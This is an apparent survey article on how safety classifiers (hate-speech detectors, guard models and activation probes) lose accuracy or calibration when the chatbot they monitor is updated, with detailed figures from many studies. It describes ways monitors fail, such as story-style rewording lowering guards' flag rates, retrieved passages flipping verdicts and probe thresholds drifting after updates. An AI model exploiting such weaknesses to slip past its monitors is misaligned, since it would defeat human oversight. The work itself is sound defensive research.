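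Safer models will make this problem worse because they write fewer hateful texts to test detectors on. Estimating a recall of about 90% to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 hateful texts. If a model wrote something hateful in one of every 1,000 attempts, researchers would need about 140,000 attempts to collect that many, and would then have to find them among the harmless answers and refusals.

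The labels are another weakness of the new set. Becker and colleagues had too many texts to label by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini. On the original texts, its labels matched the human labels 86% of the time, but it mislabelled 748 of the 4,197 harmless texts as hateful. Its F1 on hateful texts was 0.865, about the same as the best detectors tested. In a hand-checked sample of 900 new texts, its labels matched the human labels for 88% of the texts, but for only 64% of those from OPT.

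When the labels contain as many errors as the detectors make, a detector may score highly only because it makes the same mistakes as the labeller. OpenAI's current moderation model came first on the new set, with an F1 of 0.891 compared with Perspective's 0.835. Becker and colleagues suspect that it benefited because the labeller was also an OpenAI model.

### The same gap with other thresholds

Rescoring the original texts is more informative because they have human labels. Becker and colleagues reset each detector's threshold to the value that gave the highest F1 on the whole dataset. They report the F1 on hateful texts instead of the macro average.

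The detectors still scored lower on text from GPT-4 than on text from GPT-3.5. Perspective fell from 0.933 to 0.613, TweetHate from 0.909 to 0.746, and OpenAI's current moderation model from 0.941 to 0.658. OpenAI's previous moderation model scored 0.673 on GPT-4 text, so upgrading to a detector released after GPT-4 did not help.

This measure exaggerates the gap. A detector that flagged every text would score 0.84 on GPT-3.5's texts and 0.47 on GPT-4's. TweetHate's score fell by 0.16, less than that detector's would, so the drop is not evidence that TweetHate got worse.

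Becker and colleagues note in their replication that every detector improved on GPT-3.5 compared with the original study. For Perspective, this improvement is only apparent, because the two papers used different measures. The error rates calculated above imply an F1 on hateful texts of 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for GPT-4, practically the same as the replication's figures.

Becker and colleagues also plotted F1 against the threshold. For Perspective and the current moderation model, F1 has a clear peak and falls quickly on either side, which suggests that many texts receive middling scores. A modest shift in these detectors' scores therefore moves many texts across the threshold, and adjusting the threshold might correct this. For LFTW and TweetHate, the curve is flat, so most texts score either very high or very low. If one of these detectors gives a harmless text a very high score, no sensible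 threshold will correct the error.

Because one threshold was used for all six models, we don't know how many of the false positives on GPT-4's texts would disappear if the threshold were fitted to those texts alone.

### Are newer models harder to classify?

The two papers together give enough information to calculate LFTW's error rates on each model. Both report the same precision and recall on the whole dataset to three decimal places, so the thresholds must have been practically the same. One paper gives the average of the F1 scores on hateful and harmless texts, and the other gives the F1 on hateful texts, so the F1 on harmless texts can be found by subtraction. These two F1 scores and the number of texts of each kind determine the error rates.

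| Model | LFTW's recall | LFTW's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 92% | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89% | 17% |
| Baichuan2 | 89% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 91% | 37% |
| Dolly2 | 70% | 14% |
| OPT | 64% | 23% |

The replication's score for Baichuan2 cannot be right, because combined with the original average it would require an F1 above 1. The row for Baichuan2 is therefore based on the errors left after subtracting the other five models' errors from the totals. These reproduce the original study's score for Baichuan2 almost exactly, which is a good sign for the rest of the table.

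LFTW followed the same pattern as Perspective. Its recall hardly changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but its false-positive rate doubled. A higher threshold would probably not have removed many of these false positives, because LFTW's F1 changes so little with the threshold, so the problem, at least for LFTW, seems to be how it ranks texts.

On OPT and Dolly2, by contrast, the detectors' main error was missing hate speech. Both models wrote longer answers than the others, and Becker and colleagues mention that the smaller models sometimes produced nonsense. Human labellers also agreed least on texts from these two models, so some of the "missed" texts may not be clearly hateful. Low scores on OPT and on GPT-4 therefore have different causes, which an average over detectors or models would hide.

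The claim that text from newer models is harder to classify rests mainly on the comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. OPT, which Meta released in May 2022, is the oldest of the six models, yet the detectors' scores on its text are among the lowest. Vicuna and Baichuan2 both came out after GPT-3.5, but all eight detectors did better on Vicuna than on GPT-3.5, and six did better on Baichuan2. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so its similarity to GPT-3.5 may matter more than its age.

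Even the results on human comments do not show that model-written hate is easier to detect in general. HateBench's prompts ask for something toxic about a named group, and the answers tend to be blunt and to name the group. Social media comments are more varied, were labeled by different people, and may contain a different share of hate. Detectors trained on human text often transfer well to simple hate from a language model, but a new model can still raise their error rates sharply.

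The newest model in either study is a version of GPT-5-nano from August 2025. Neither paper has results for models released in 2026.

### Classifiers trained on a model's own text

Most of the detectors in HateBench were trained on human-written text, so every language model was a new source of text for them. There is much less research on what happens when a developer trains a classifier on one model's output and keeps using it for the next model.

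The best-known training set of this kind is *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022), which contains 274,186 sentences about 13 minority groups, all written by GPT-3. The model was given hateful or harmless example sentences about a group and continued with similar ones. Half the sentences came from hateful examples, and 98% contain no slurs or swearing. Each group also appears about equally often in both halves, so a classifier cannot rely on such words or on the name of the group.

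They then trained two existing detectors further on these sentences and measured AUROC, which does not depend on the share of hateful texts. HateBERT's AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.96 on other GPT-3 sentences, and from 0.47–0.60 to 0.66–0.71 on three collections of human-written text. The other detector's AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.93 on the GPT-3 sentences and by 0.05 to 0.09 on the human-written collections.

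Training on GPT-3's text also helped the detectors on human text, as the dataset was intended to do. But they became far better at ranking GPT-3's text than text from other sources. Some of what they learned was probably specific to GPT-3 or to the example sentences. The human collections also differ in topics and labelling rules, so authorship alone does not explain the gap. Hartvigsen and colleagues did not test the detectors on a later language model.

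*Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to such a test. A classifier trained on ToxiGen missed 34% of the toxic sentences in ToxiGen and 75% of the toxic answers by GPT-3.5. However, those answers were part of a conversation and were meant to be subtle. The same classifier missed 55% of toxic texts in an older collection of conversations between people and chatbots, which suggests that the change from single sentences to dialogue explains much of the difference.

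For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a public demonstration of Vicuna in the spring of 2023, 7% of which were toxic. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, separately on several datasets. It reached an F1 of 0.305 on these prompts when trained on ToxiGen, compared with 0.721 when trained on other prompts from the same demonstration.

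Most of that difference came from false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text, which was also the bigger problem for Perspective on GPT-4. The version trained on ToxiGen caught 61% of the toxic prompts, not far below the other version's 69%, but only 20% of its flags were correct, against 76%. But people wrote these test prompts, so the study measures a shift from model-written statements to user requests. When Lin and colleagues trained and tested a classifier on Vicuna's answers alone, it was worse at recognising toxic exchanges than one given the prompts (0.633 against 0.721). They did not test the answers-only classifier on any other chatbot.

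On ToxicChat, Perspective's recommended threshold of 0.7 was far too high and caught under 3% of the toxic prompts. Higher scores still went with a greater chance of toxicity, so Lin and colleagues used a cut-off of about 0.04 to decide which prompts needed human labels. In a trial, this cut-off missed only one of 48 toxic prompts, and in the first round of collection it set aside 61% of all prompts as harmless.

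None of these experiments trains a toxicity classifier on the output of one version of a chatbot and tests it on the output of the next version, with the same prompts and labelling rules. Without such a test, it is hard to tell how much of a classifier's decline comes from the new model's style and how much from a change in what people ask it.

Researchers have run that kind of test for a related task, detecting whether a person or a language model wrote a text. *EvoBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 such detectors on 29 versions of models from seven families. The AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT, which judges a text by how closely its wording matches what a language model would choose, fell from 0.91 on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to 0.65 on Claude 3.5 Haiku, released seven months later. Across three versions of Alibaba's Qwen, it rose slightly, from 0.80 to 0.83. These detectors rely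 on traces of style that an update can change, especially if the new version writes more like a person. A toxicity classifier has a steadier target, because whether a text is a threat doesn't depend on which model wrote it. Even authorship detectors don't always get worse when the model changes. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a detector trained on ChatGPT's answers kept an AUROC of at least 0.976 on five models that were not in its training data, as long as the questions came from the same collection. On a different collection of questions, another detector with the same training dropped to between 0.50 and 0.61, close to guessing, whichever model had written the answers.

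## Why safety classifiers for chatbot answers depend on which chatbot wrote them

Guard models have an advantage over the hate speech detectors in HateBench because their developers trained them on chatbot conversations instead of tweets. But most were trained on answers from only a few chatbots, and their error rates can change when a different chatbot writes the answers.

### How a guard model reaches a verdict

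*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) includes the full prompt given to several guard models, which is based on the one for Meta's Llama Guard 4. The prompt tells the guard to check the chatbot's messages for unsafe content. It then lists the policy's categories, such as fraud, malware and privacy violation, followed by the conversation, and asks for a verdict on the chatbot's last message only. The guard must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, name the categories on the second.

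The guard's score depends only on the difference between the raw numbers it assigns to "unsafe" and "safe". A difference of 0.5 gives a 62% probability of harm and a difference of −0.5 gives 38%, so a small change in wording that lowers the difference by 1 can reverse a borderline verdict. If the difference starts at 4, the same change only lowers the probability from 98% to 95%.

Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard and WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI, made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, and that this confidence was often unjustified. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are among the best at telling safe from unsafe text, but their probabilities are less reliable than a competitor's. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that when a guard writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, its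 confidence becomes extreme. When few false positives are allowed, that guard catches far fewer harmful texts than a simpler classifier.

Some guards also let the operator decide how to treat borderline cases. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which the operator can count as safe or unsafe. When Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested it on prompts in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, counting the label as unsafe raised recall from 47% to 84% and lowered precision from 89% to 69%. The choice would matter more with a chatbot that writes many borderline answers.

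A safety classifier's score for an answer also depends on the request. Liu and colleagues replaced chatbot answers with a single space, which cannot be harmful. The first three versions of Llama Guard rated these blank answers 62% to 63% likely to be safe, on average, when the request was safe, but only 16% to 29% when it was unsafe. A classifier influenced by the request in this way may flag a new chatbot's harmless answers to harmful requests, although a blank answer is not the same as a real refusal.

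### Nine guards and ten chatbots

Liu and colleagues seem to have been the first to measure systematically how guard models' results depend on which chatbot wrote the answer. They used 540 labelled answers by ten open chatbots from the validation set of HarmBench. HarmBench is a benchmark of harmful requests, and its developers also released two classifiers. Many of the requests included attempts to bypass the chatbots' safety training.

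The table shows the eight guards whose training sources Liu and colleagues describe. NVIDIA's guard, Aegis, has a stricter and a more lenient version. The averages are unweighted means of the ten F1 scores.

| Guard | Source of the answers in its training data | Average F1 | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (first version) | Meta's internal Llama models | 62% | 44.4% (Llama 2) | 74.6% (Koala) |
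| Llama Guard 2 | Meta's internal Llama models | 78% | 70.0% (OpenChat) | 88.9% (Qwen) |
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta's internal Llama models | 80% | 60.0% (Llama 2) | 91.2% (Starling) |
| Aegis, stricter | Mistral | 68% | 31.2% (Llama 2) | 89.3% (Zephyr) |
| Aegis, more lenient | Mistral | 67% | 33.3% (Llama 2) | 83.3% (Starling) |
| HarmBench classifier built on Llama 2 | Various models | 89% | 70.6% (Llama 2) | 100% (Qwen) |
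| HarmBench classifier built on Mistral | Various models | 90% | 80.0% (Llama 2) | 100% (Qwen) |
| WildGuard | Various models | 87% | 80.0% (Llama 2) | 94.5% (Zephyr) |

Liu and colleagues conclude that training a guard on answers from various chatbots helps it generalise to others. The three guards with varied training data have the highest averages, but the spread within each row is a poor measure of how much it matters which chatbot wrote the answer.

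### Few harmful answers from Llama 2

Eight of the nine guards had their lowest F1 scores on Llama 2's answers, probably because few of those answers were harmful. A smaller share of harmful answers lowers F1 even if the error rates stay the same. Liu and colleagues report how many answers each chatbot contributed, from 33 by Zephyr to 69 by Llama 2, but not how many of them were harmful.

Some of the missing numbers follow from the F1 scores. F1 equals 2c / (2c + e), where c is the number of harmful answers the guard caught and e is its total number of errors. On Zephyr's 33 answers, WildGuard could get an F1 of 94.5% only by catching 26 harmful answers and making three errors. Between 26 and 29 of the answers were therefore harmful, depending on how many of the errors were harmful answers it missed.

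The F1 scores for Llama 2 are consistent with several possible counts of harmful answers, the smallest being six out of 69. All nine scores match simple fractions such as 4/5, 5/9 and 12/17, which would be unlikely if dozens of the answers had been harmful. Llama Guard's confidence also matched its accuracy better on Llama 2's answers than on any other chatbot's, even though its F1 was lowest on Llama 2. This would be expected if nearly all the answers were harmless, because a guard that confidently calls them safe would usually be right.

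Suppose seven of Llama 2's answers and 27 of Zephyr's were harmful. A guard that catches 90% of harmful answers and flags 40% of harmless ones, regardless of which chatbot wrote them, would have an F1 of 33% on Llama 2 and 91% on Zephyr. The stricter version of Aegis scored 31% and 89%. It could therefore have scored much lower on Llama 2 even if its error rates were the same for both chatbots.

### Does training on more chatbots help?

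Comparing different guards on the same answers avoids the problem of proportions but still favours the HarmBench classifiers, because their developers used this validation set while building them. The confidence of the classifier built on Llama 2 was off by an average of 15.1 percentage points on HarmBench's own answers and 52.5 points on answers from WildGuard's developers. WildGuard's high average on HarmBench is better evidence that varied training data helps. However, WildGuard also differs from Llama Guard and Aegis in other ways, and Liu and colleagues didn't train the same guard on one chatbot's answers and then on answers from several.

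The closest thing to such an experiment is comparing Aegis with the original Llama Guard, because NVIDIA made Aegis by training Llama Guard further on Mistral's answers. The stricter version of Aegis had an F1 about 17 points higher than Llama Guard's on Solar, OpenChat, Starling and Zephyr, which all descend from Mistral 7B. On the other six chatbots, the difference ranged from −13 to +3 points. For the more lenient version, the difference ranged from +8 to +17 points on the four Mistral descendants and from −11 to +10 on the others.

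This suggests that a guard works best on close relatives of the chatbot that supplied its training answers. If so, it should work better on a similar successor than on an unrelated model. But each of the four relatives contributed only 33 to 45 answers, and a guard that flags more answers improves most on chatbots whose answers are mostly harmful, such as Zephyr.

A newer guard isn't always better. In Liu and colleagues' test, Llama Guard's average F1 rose with each of its first three versions. *GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on examples based on published policies. From version 2 to version 4, Llama Guard's F1 rose from 50% to 62% on examples for messaging and posting platforms, but fell from 64% to 6% on examples based on the European Union's data protection law.

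*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) removes the difference in proportions by using equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers from each chatbot, all labeled by humans. When users made harmful requests without any trick, the HarmBench classifier built on Llama 2 correctly classified 45% of the answers by Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those by a larger model, Google's Gemma 27B, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For another classifier in the study, moving the threshold would not have helped much, because its AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's answers never exceeded 0.64.

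These figures exaggerate how badly the classifiers do in ordinary use. The sample contains only answers that a separate classifier had flagged, so every harmless answer in it had already been misclassified once. The difference between the two chatbots is more informative than the low accuracy, though this filtering may have selected harder cases from one chatbot than from the other.

### Confidence also depends on the chatbot

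Liu and colleagues mainly measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy. It ranged from 3.0 percentage points for the Mistral-based HarmBench classifier on Qwen's answers to 49.4 for Llama Guard on Solar's. It also varied widely for a single guard. WildGuard's error was 9 points on Qwen's answers and 37 on Koala's. An operator who sends only low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers would therefore miss far more mistakes with some chatbots than with others.

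These numbers are rough because each is based on at most 69 answers sorted into 15 bins. They also depend on the share of harmful answers, as Llama Guard's good calibration on Llama 2 illustrates. But that share is the same for every guard judging the same chatbot, so it cannot fully explain why Llama Guard's calibration was worse on Solar than on Koala, while WildGuard's was worse on Koala.

Liu and colleagues tried to correct the guards' confidence with temperature scaling, which divides both raw numbers by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50% but doesn't change the ranking of the answers or any verdict at a threshold of 50%. They chose one T for each guard on a separate set of prompts, but a single constant cannot correct a gap that differs between chatbots. Llama Guard's average error over the ten chatbots fell only from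 31.7 to 29.0 points, and it still ranged from 9 on Llama 2 to 47 on Solar.

### Tone, layout, hedging and length

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of style by having a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news reports and as stories. A person then labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels, and the two sets of labels matched in at least 99% of cases. Any change in a safety classifier's error rates must therefore come almost entirely from the style.

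The story versions had the largest effect:

| Guard | Harmful answers missed, original → story | Harmless answers flagged, original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier built on Llama 2 | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

The first three guards missed more harmful answers and flagged fewer harmless ones, as would be expected if the story style lowered all their scores. A lower threshold might correct that. The style may also have made the guards worse at ranking harmful answers above harmless ones, but Eiras and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure this. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful answers and flagged slightly more harmless ones. Each percentage is based on 50 answers, so WildGuard's increase is five more misses. WildGuard and the HarmBench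 classifier were both trained on varied data, but the change of style still affected them.

Layout mattered less. With bullet points, no guard's miss rate changed by more than two percentage points, and the HarmBench classifier flagged fewer harmless answers. The news style doubled that classifier's miss rate to 24% but hardly changed the other guards' miss rates.

A new chatbot may also refuse differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* rates answers on a scale from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Level 2 covers answers that seem to engage but steer away, and level 3 covers answers that give some relevant information with heavy caveats. Answers at level 3 or above count as harmful. A chatbot that replaces flat refusals with cautious partial answers produces more text near this boundary, where the correct label depends on whether the caveats outweigh the information. The study found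 no consistent relationship between the classifiers' scores and the human ratings.

Some polite phrases can also change a verdict. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) notes that safe answers about misinformation often cite sources, and that refusals often end with an offer to help with something else. The study tested whether adding such features to an answer changes how safe a language model judges it to be. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which cites this work, an apologetic opening alone shifted these judges' preferences by up to 98%. The judges were choosing the safer of two answers, and a small change to either answer can change that choice, so this figure isn't an error rate for guards that score one answer at a time.

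*Safer or Luckier?* also tested longer versions of answers with the same meaning. No published study seems to measure how length alone affects the error rates of guard models that judge a single answer. Length can still matter, because a filter that reads only up to a fixed limit misses more of the text from a chatbot that writes longer answers. Liu and colleagues set a maximum answer length of 500, presumably in tokens (words or parts of words), so their guards could not detect any harm that came later.

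### Visible reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can be harmful even when the answer is not. In an example from *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a user asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model describes ways to do it in its reasoning and then refuses in its answer.

Wu and colleagues tested 18 guards on 5,000 pairs of reasoning and final answer. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B wrote them, along with altered versions of both models that rarely refuse. Three larger language models supplied the labels by majority vote, with people labelling the cases in which those models could not point to supporting text. Of the 18 guards, 14 had a lower F1 on the reasoning than on the answers. Here are four of them:

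| Guard | F1 on requests | F1 on reasoning | F1 on final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |

The share of unsafe text was almost equal in the reasoning (46%) and the answers (45%), so it does not explain the gap between the last two columns. WildGuard lost ten points despite its varied training data, which probably contained no reasoning of this kind. YuFeng-XGuard lost only two points, so the problem isn't inherent to guard models.

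Training guards on reasoning may help. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) tests guards on reasoning about images and text. Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 of 79.6%, compared with 93.1% for a guard trained on such reasoning. But the same team built the new guard and the benchmark, so the benchmark probably favours their guard.

### Retrieved documents and tool calls

An operator can change what a guard reads without replacing the chatbot, for example by letting the chatbot look things up. She et al. gave eight chatbots 6,795 harmful requests, each with five passages from Wikipedia, and collected 54,179 answers. Five guards then judged every answer twice, once with only the request and once with the request and the passages. Three guards were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's open models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, prompted to act as guards.

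On average, the guards changed their verdict in 8.4% of cases, even though the answer was the same both times. She and colleagues checked 150 of the changes by hand and found that 64% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes. Telling the guards to ignore the passages helped all five only slightly.

How often a guard changed its verdict also depended on which chatbot wrote the answer, and the chatbots ranked differently for different guards. Llama Guard 2 and 4 changed their verdicts least often on answers by Google's Gemma-7B, while GPT-oss-20B changed its verdicts most often on those answers. Because all the chatbots received the same requests, the difference must come from their answers. No chatbot is therefore easy or hard for every guard to judge, and testing one guard on a new model is little help in predicting how another guard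 will do. However, the rate of changes doesn't measure accuracy, and some chatbots may have written more borderline answers than others.

Models that act as agents call tools, such as a web search or a payment service, so a guard has to judge their actions as well as their prose. *ToolSafe* (2026) gives guards the user's request, the interaction history, descriptions of the available tools and the planned call, with the history and the call formatted as JSON. This input looks quite different from an ordinary conversation.

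*AgentDoG* (2026) instead splits an agent's record into pairs of one incoming message and one response. The message may come from the user or from the agent's environment, such as a tool call's result. A guard judges each pair, and the whole record counts as unsafe if the guard flags any pair that begins with a user's message. The other pairs don't affect the verdict. If a guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless pairs and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 33% of harmless records with 20 pairs that count. A new agent that goes back to the user more often would therefore trigger more false alarms, even if each exchange were as easy to judge as before. No published study seems to measure how a guard's errors change when one agent model replaces another on the same tasks.

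### New tasks and new releases

People also use new models for new tasks. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) told five chatbots to summarise the prompts from four toxicity benchmarks instead of responding to them. Each benchmark has its own classifier. On DoNotAnswer, a benchmark of harmful instructions whose classifier looks for refusals, GPT-3.5's refusal rate fell from 92% to 38%. On HarmBench, the share of Mistral's answers that the classifier labelled harmful fell from 89% to 13%.

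The summaries were new texts, so these changes don't measure classifier errors alone. They do show how much the results depend on what a classifier is meant to detect. A sentence such as "the user wants to know how to pick a lock" is neither a refusal nor any help in picking a lock. DoNotAnswer's measure counts it against the chatbot, while a classifier meant to detect harmful help should not flag it.

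Changing the subject of the requests also had large effects. When Gugg and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite HarmBench's requests to fit finance, the share of Mistral's answers that the classifier called harmful fell from 89% to 15%. For sports, it fell to 72%. They suggest that specialised vocabulary makes harm harder for classifiers to detect, but Mistral may also have given fewer harmful answers to the finance requests. The two explanations are hard to separate without human labels for the answers. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) tested judges that grade answers in general, not their safety, and found that nearly all did worse on new answers to unfamiliar questions than on new answers to questions from their training data.

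The same uncertainty affects comparisons between successive frontier models. *RAIL Guard* (2026) scores answers for responsible behaviour and fails those below 7. In all four subject areas with results for both models, it failed a smaller share of GPT-5.3's answers (1.5% to 13.5%) than of GPT-5.2's (4% to 31%). GPT-5.3 may have given better answers, or it may have written in a style that the evaluator scores more highly. To find out which, people would have to label a sample of both models' answers under the same rules.

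## What a model update does to classifiers that read the model's internal activations

An activation probe reads a chatbot's internal activations, whereas a guard model reads ordinary text whichever chatbot it is checking. An update to the chatbot can therefore change the probe's input even when the prompt is identical.

### A weighted sum and a threshold

A language model processes a prompt in layers. At each layer it turns every token into a list of numbers, often several thousand, known as a hidden state. Shire and Kim average the hidden states of the prompt's tokens at one layer. They then standardise each average by subtracting its mean over the probe's training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. If the results are z₁ to zₙ, the prompt's score is

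s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

The probe flags the prompt if s is at least the threshold T. The developer fits the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b by logistic regression on labelled prompts, then chooses T using separate harmless prompts, for example so that the probe flags 1% of them.

Probes need little extra computation because the language model already computes the hidden states, and the probe adds only one weighted sum. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, report that linear probes perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, with virtually no extra computation. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built more elaborate probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best were about as accurate as a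 Gemini model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put probes based on this work into the public versions of Gemini.

The disadvantage of a probe is that its weights fit only one model. Suppose a probe has two weights, 2 and −1, no constant and a threshold of 2. If a prompt's two values are 1.5 and 0.5, its score is 2.5 and the probe flags it. If an update changes the values for the same prompt to 1.0 and 0.9, the score drops to 1.1 and the probe no longer flags it. If the new model's hidden states have a different length, the old probe can't run, which is why Shire and Kim had to leave out the update from Google's Gemma 2 to Gemma 3.

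### Simulated updates and real ones

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much an update matters. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated updates by adding random noise to embeddings. They took 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic, and recorded the last token's hidden state, or embedding, for each comment in small Qwen models. They scaled each embedding to length 1 and trained a linear classifier on them. A perturbation of 0.02 to the test embeddings lowered AUROC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

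The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and its confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of its errors. An operator who watched only the average confidence might not have noticed that the classifier had stopped working. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that developers must retrain such classifiers at every model update.

Shire and Kim studied 16 real, public model updates. For each, they trained probes on the older model and applied them to the newer one, keeping the weights and thresholds fixed. They tested two of the updates on two collections of prompts, giving 18 comparisons. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell to about a twentieth of its original value in one. The table shows eight of the 18 comparisons.

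| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Recall, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base → Instruct | × 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base → Instruct | × 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B → Llama 3.1 8B (both base) | × 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base → first fine-tuning | × 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
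| OLMo 2 7B, first → second fine-tuning | × 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct → Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | × 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct → Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | × 1.0 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 → v0.2 | × 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

A base model has been trained only to continue text, and an Instruct model has been trained further as a chatbot. The first three rows use a different set of test prompts, so their recall figures aren't comparable with those in the other rows.

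In the worst case, shown in the first row, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Recall also rose, as it did in all ten comparisons with a large increase in false positives. The failure in the last row is more dangerous because the probe lost half of its recall while AUROC barely changed.

There was a large change in eight of the nine comparisons in the first batch, which all started from base models, and in three of the nine in the second batch, where nearly all the models were already chatbots. Updates from one chatbot version to the next may therefore do less damage. But the batches also used different prompt formats, and Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference in results to the kind of update. All the models have at most 9 billion parameters.

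### Why random noise is a poor stand-in for an update

By Sahoo and colleagues' formula, the noise in their simulation was larger than they describe. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the embedding's 896 numbers. The total length of that noise is about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself, so it turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. They describe 0.02 as about 2% of the embedding's length, or a turn of roughly one degree.

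The size of the shift alone doesn't explain the collapse, though. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), Tsatsos compared base models with real successors. The direction that best separated safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probes' AUROC changed by less than 0.03.

What matters more is whether all texts move together. If an update adds a list of changes e to a text's values z, the new score is

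s(z + e) = s(z) + w₁e₁ + … + wₙeₙ

If e is the same for every text, every score changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. The simulation drew new noise for each text, which randomly moved some harmful texts down and some harmless ones up. A real update changes one set of weights that processes every text, so much of the movement is the same across texts.

One simulated result doesn't fit this account. Sahoo and colleagues also added the same vector to every text's representation, and they report that AUROC again fell to around 50%. By their own formulas this should hardly have changed the ranking, because the only other step, rescaling to length 1, has a tiny effect at these sizes. They don't explain the discrepancy, but they do warn that real updates may cause different kinds of drift from the simulated ones. Their finding about confidence is still a useful warning, but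 the drop in AUROC to chance level is weak evidence about what happens when a developer releases a new version.

### How 1% becomes 15%

An update that shifts every score equally preserves their ranking but can still make the old threshold unsuitable. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, and the developer sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean so that only 1% of harmless prompts exceed it. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. AUROC stays the same because the harmful prompts' scores rise by the same amount.

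Strict thresholds are very sensitive to such shifts because they lie in the tail of the distribution. A shift of 0.27 standard deviations can double a false-positive rate of 1%.

A shift alone doesn't fully explain the Mistral result. With a threshold set for 5% false positives, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would raise the false positive rate to about 36%, but Shire and Kim measured roughly a fivefold increase, to about 26%. If the scores are normally distributed, both measurements fit a smaller shift of about 0.5 standard deviations and a spread 1.8 times as wide. Like shifting all the scores by the same amount, stretching them by the same factor doesn't change their ranking.

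Shire and Kim's two-moment model allows for both effects. Let μ₀ and σ₀ be the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ those after it. The model replaces each old score s with

μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

It then counts how many of these adjusted scores reach the old threshold. The method only shifts and rescales the old scores, which preserves the shape of their distribution, so it doesn't need to assume that the distribution is normal.

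Before they had scores for the second batch of updates, Shire and Kim recorded their predictions for 63 comparisons at various layers. The model came within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in the false-positive rate in 90.5% of them. Many of those were easy cases because the rate hardly changed. In the 22 comparisons where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was within that margin in 17, and a version that allowed only a shift was within it in 9. The model needs the new mean and spread of the same prompts' scores, so it can explain a change afterwards but can't forecast it.

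### Checking the false-positive rate without labels

The same idea gives operators a check they can run before they deploy an updated model. They need the harmless prompts that they used to set the threshold, which they can run through the new model without any new labels. From the means and standard deviations of the old and new scores, Shire and Kim estimate the ratio of the new false-positive rate to the old one:

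G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

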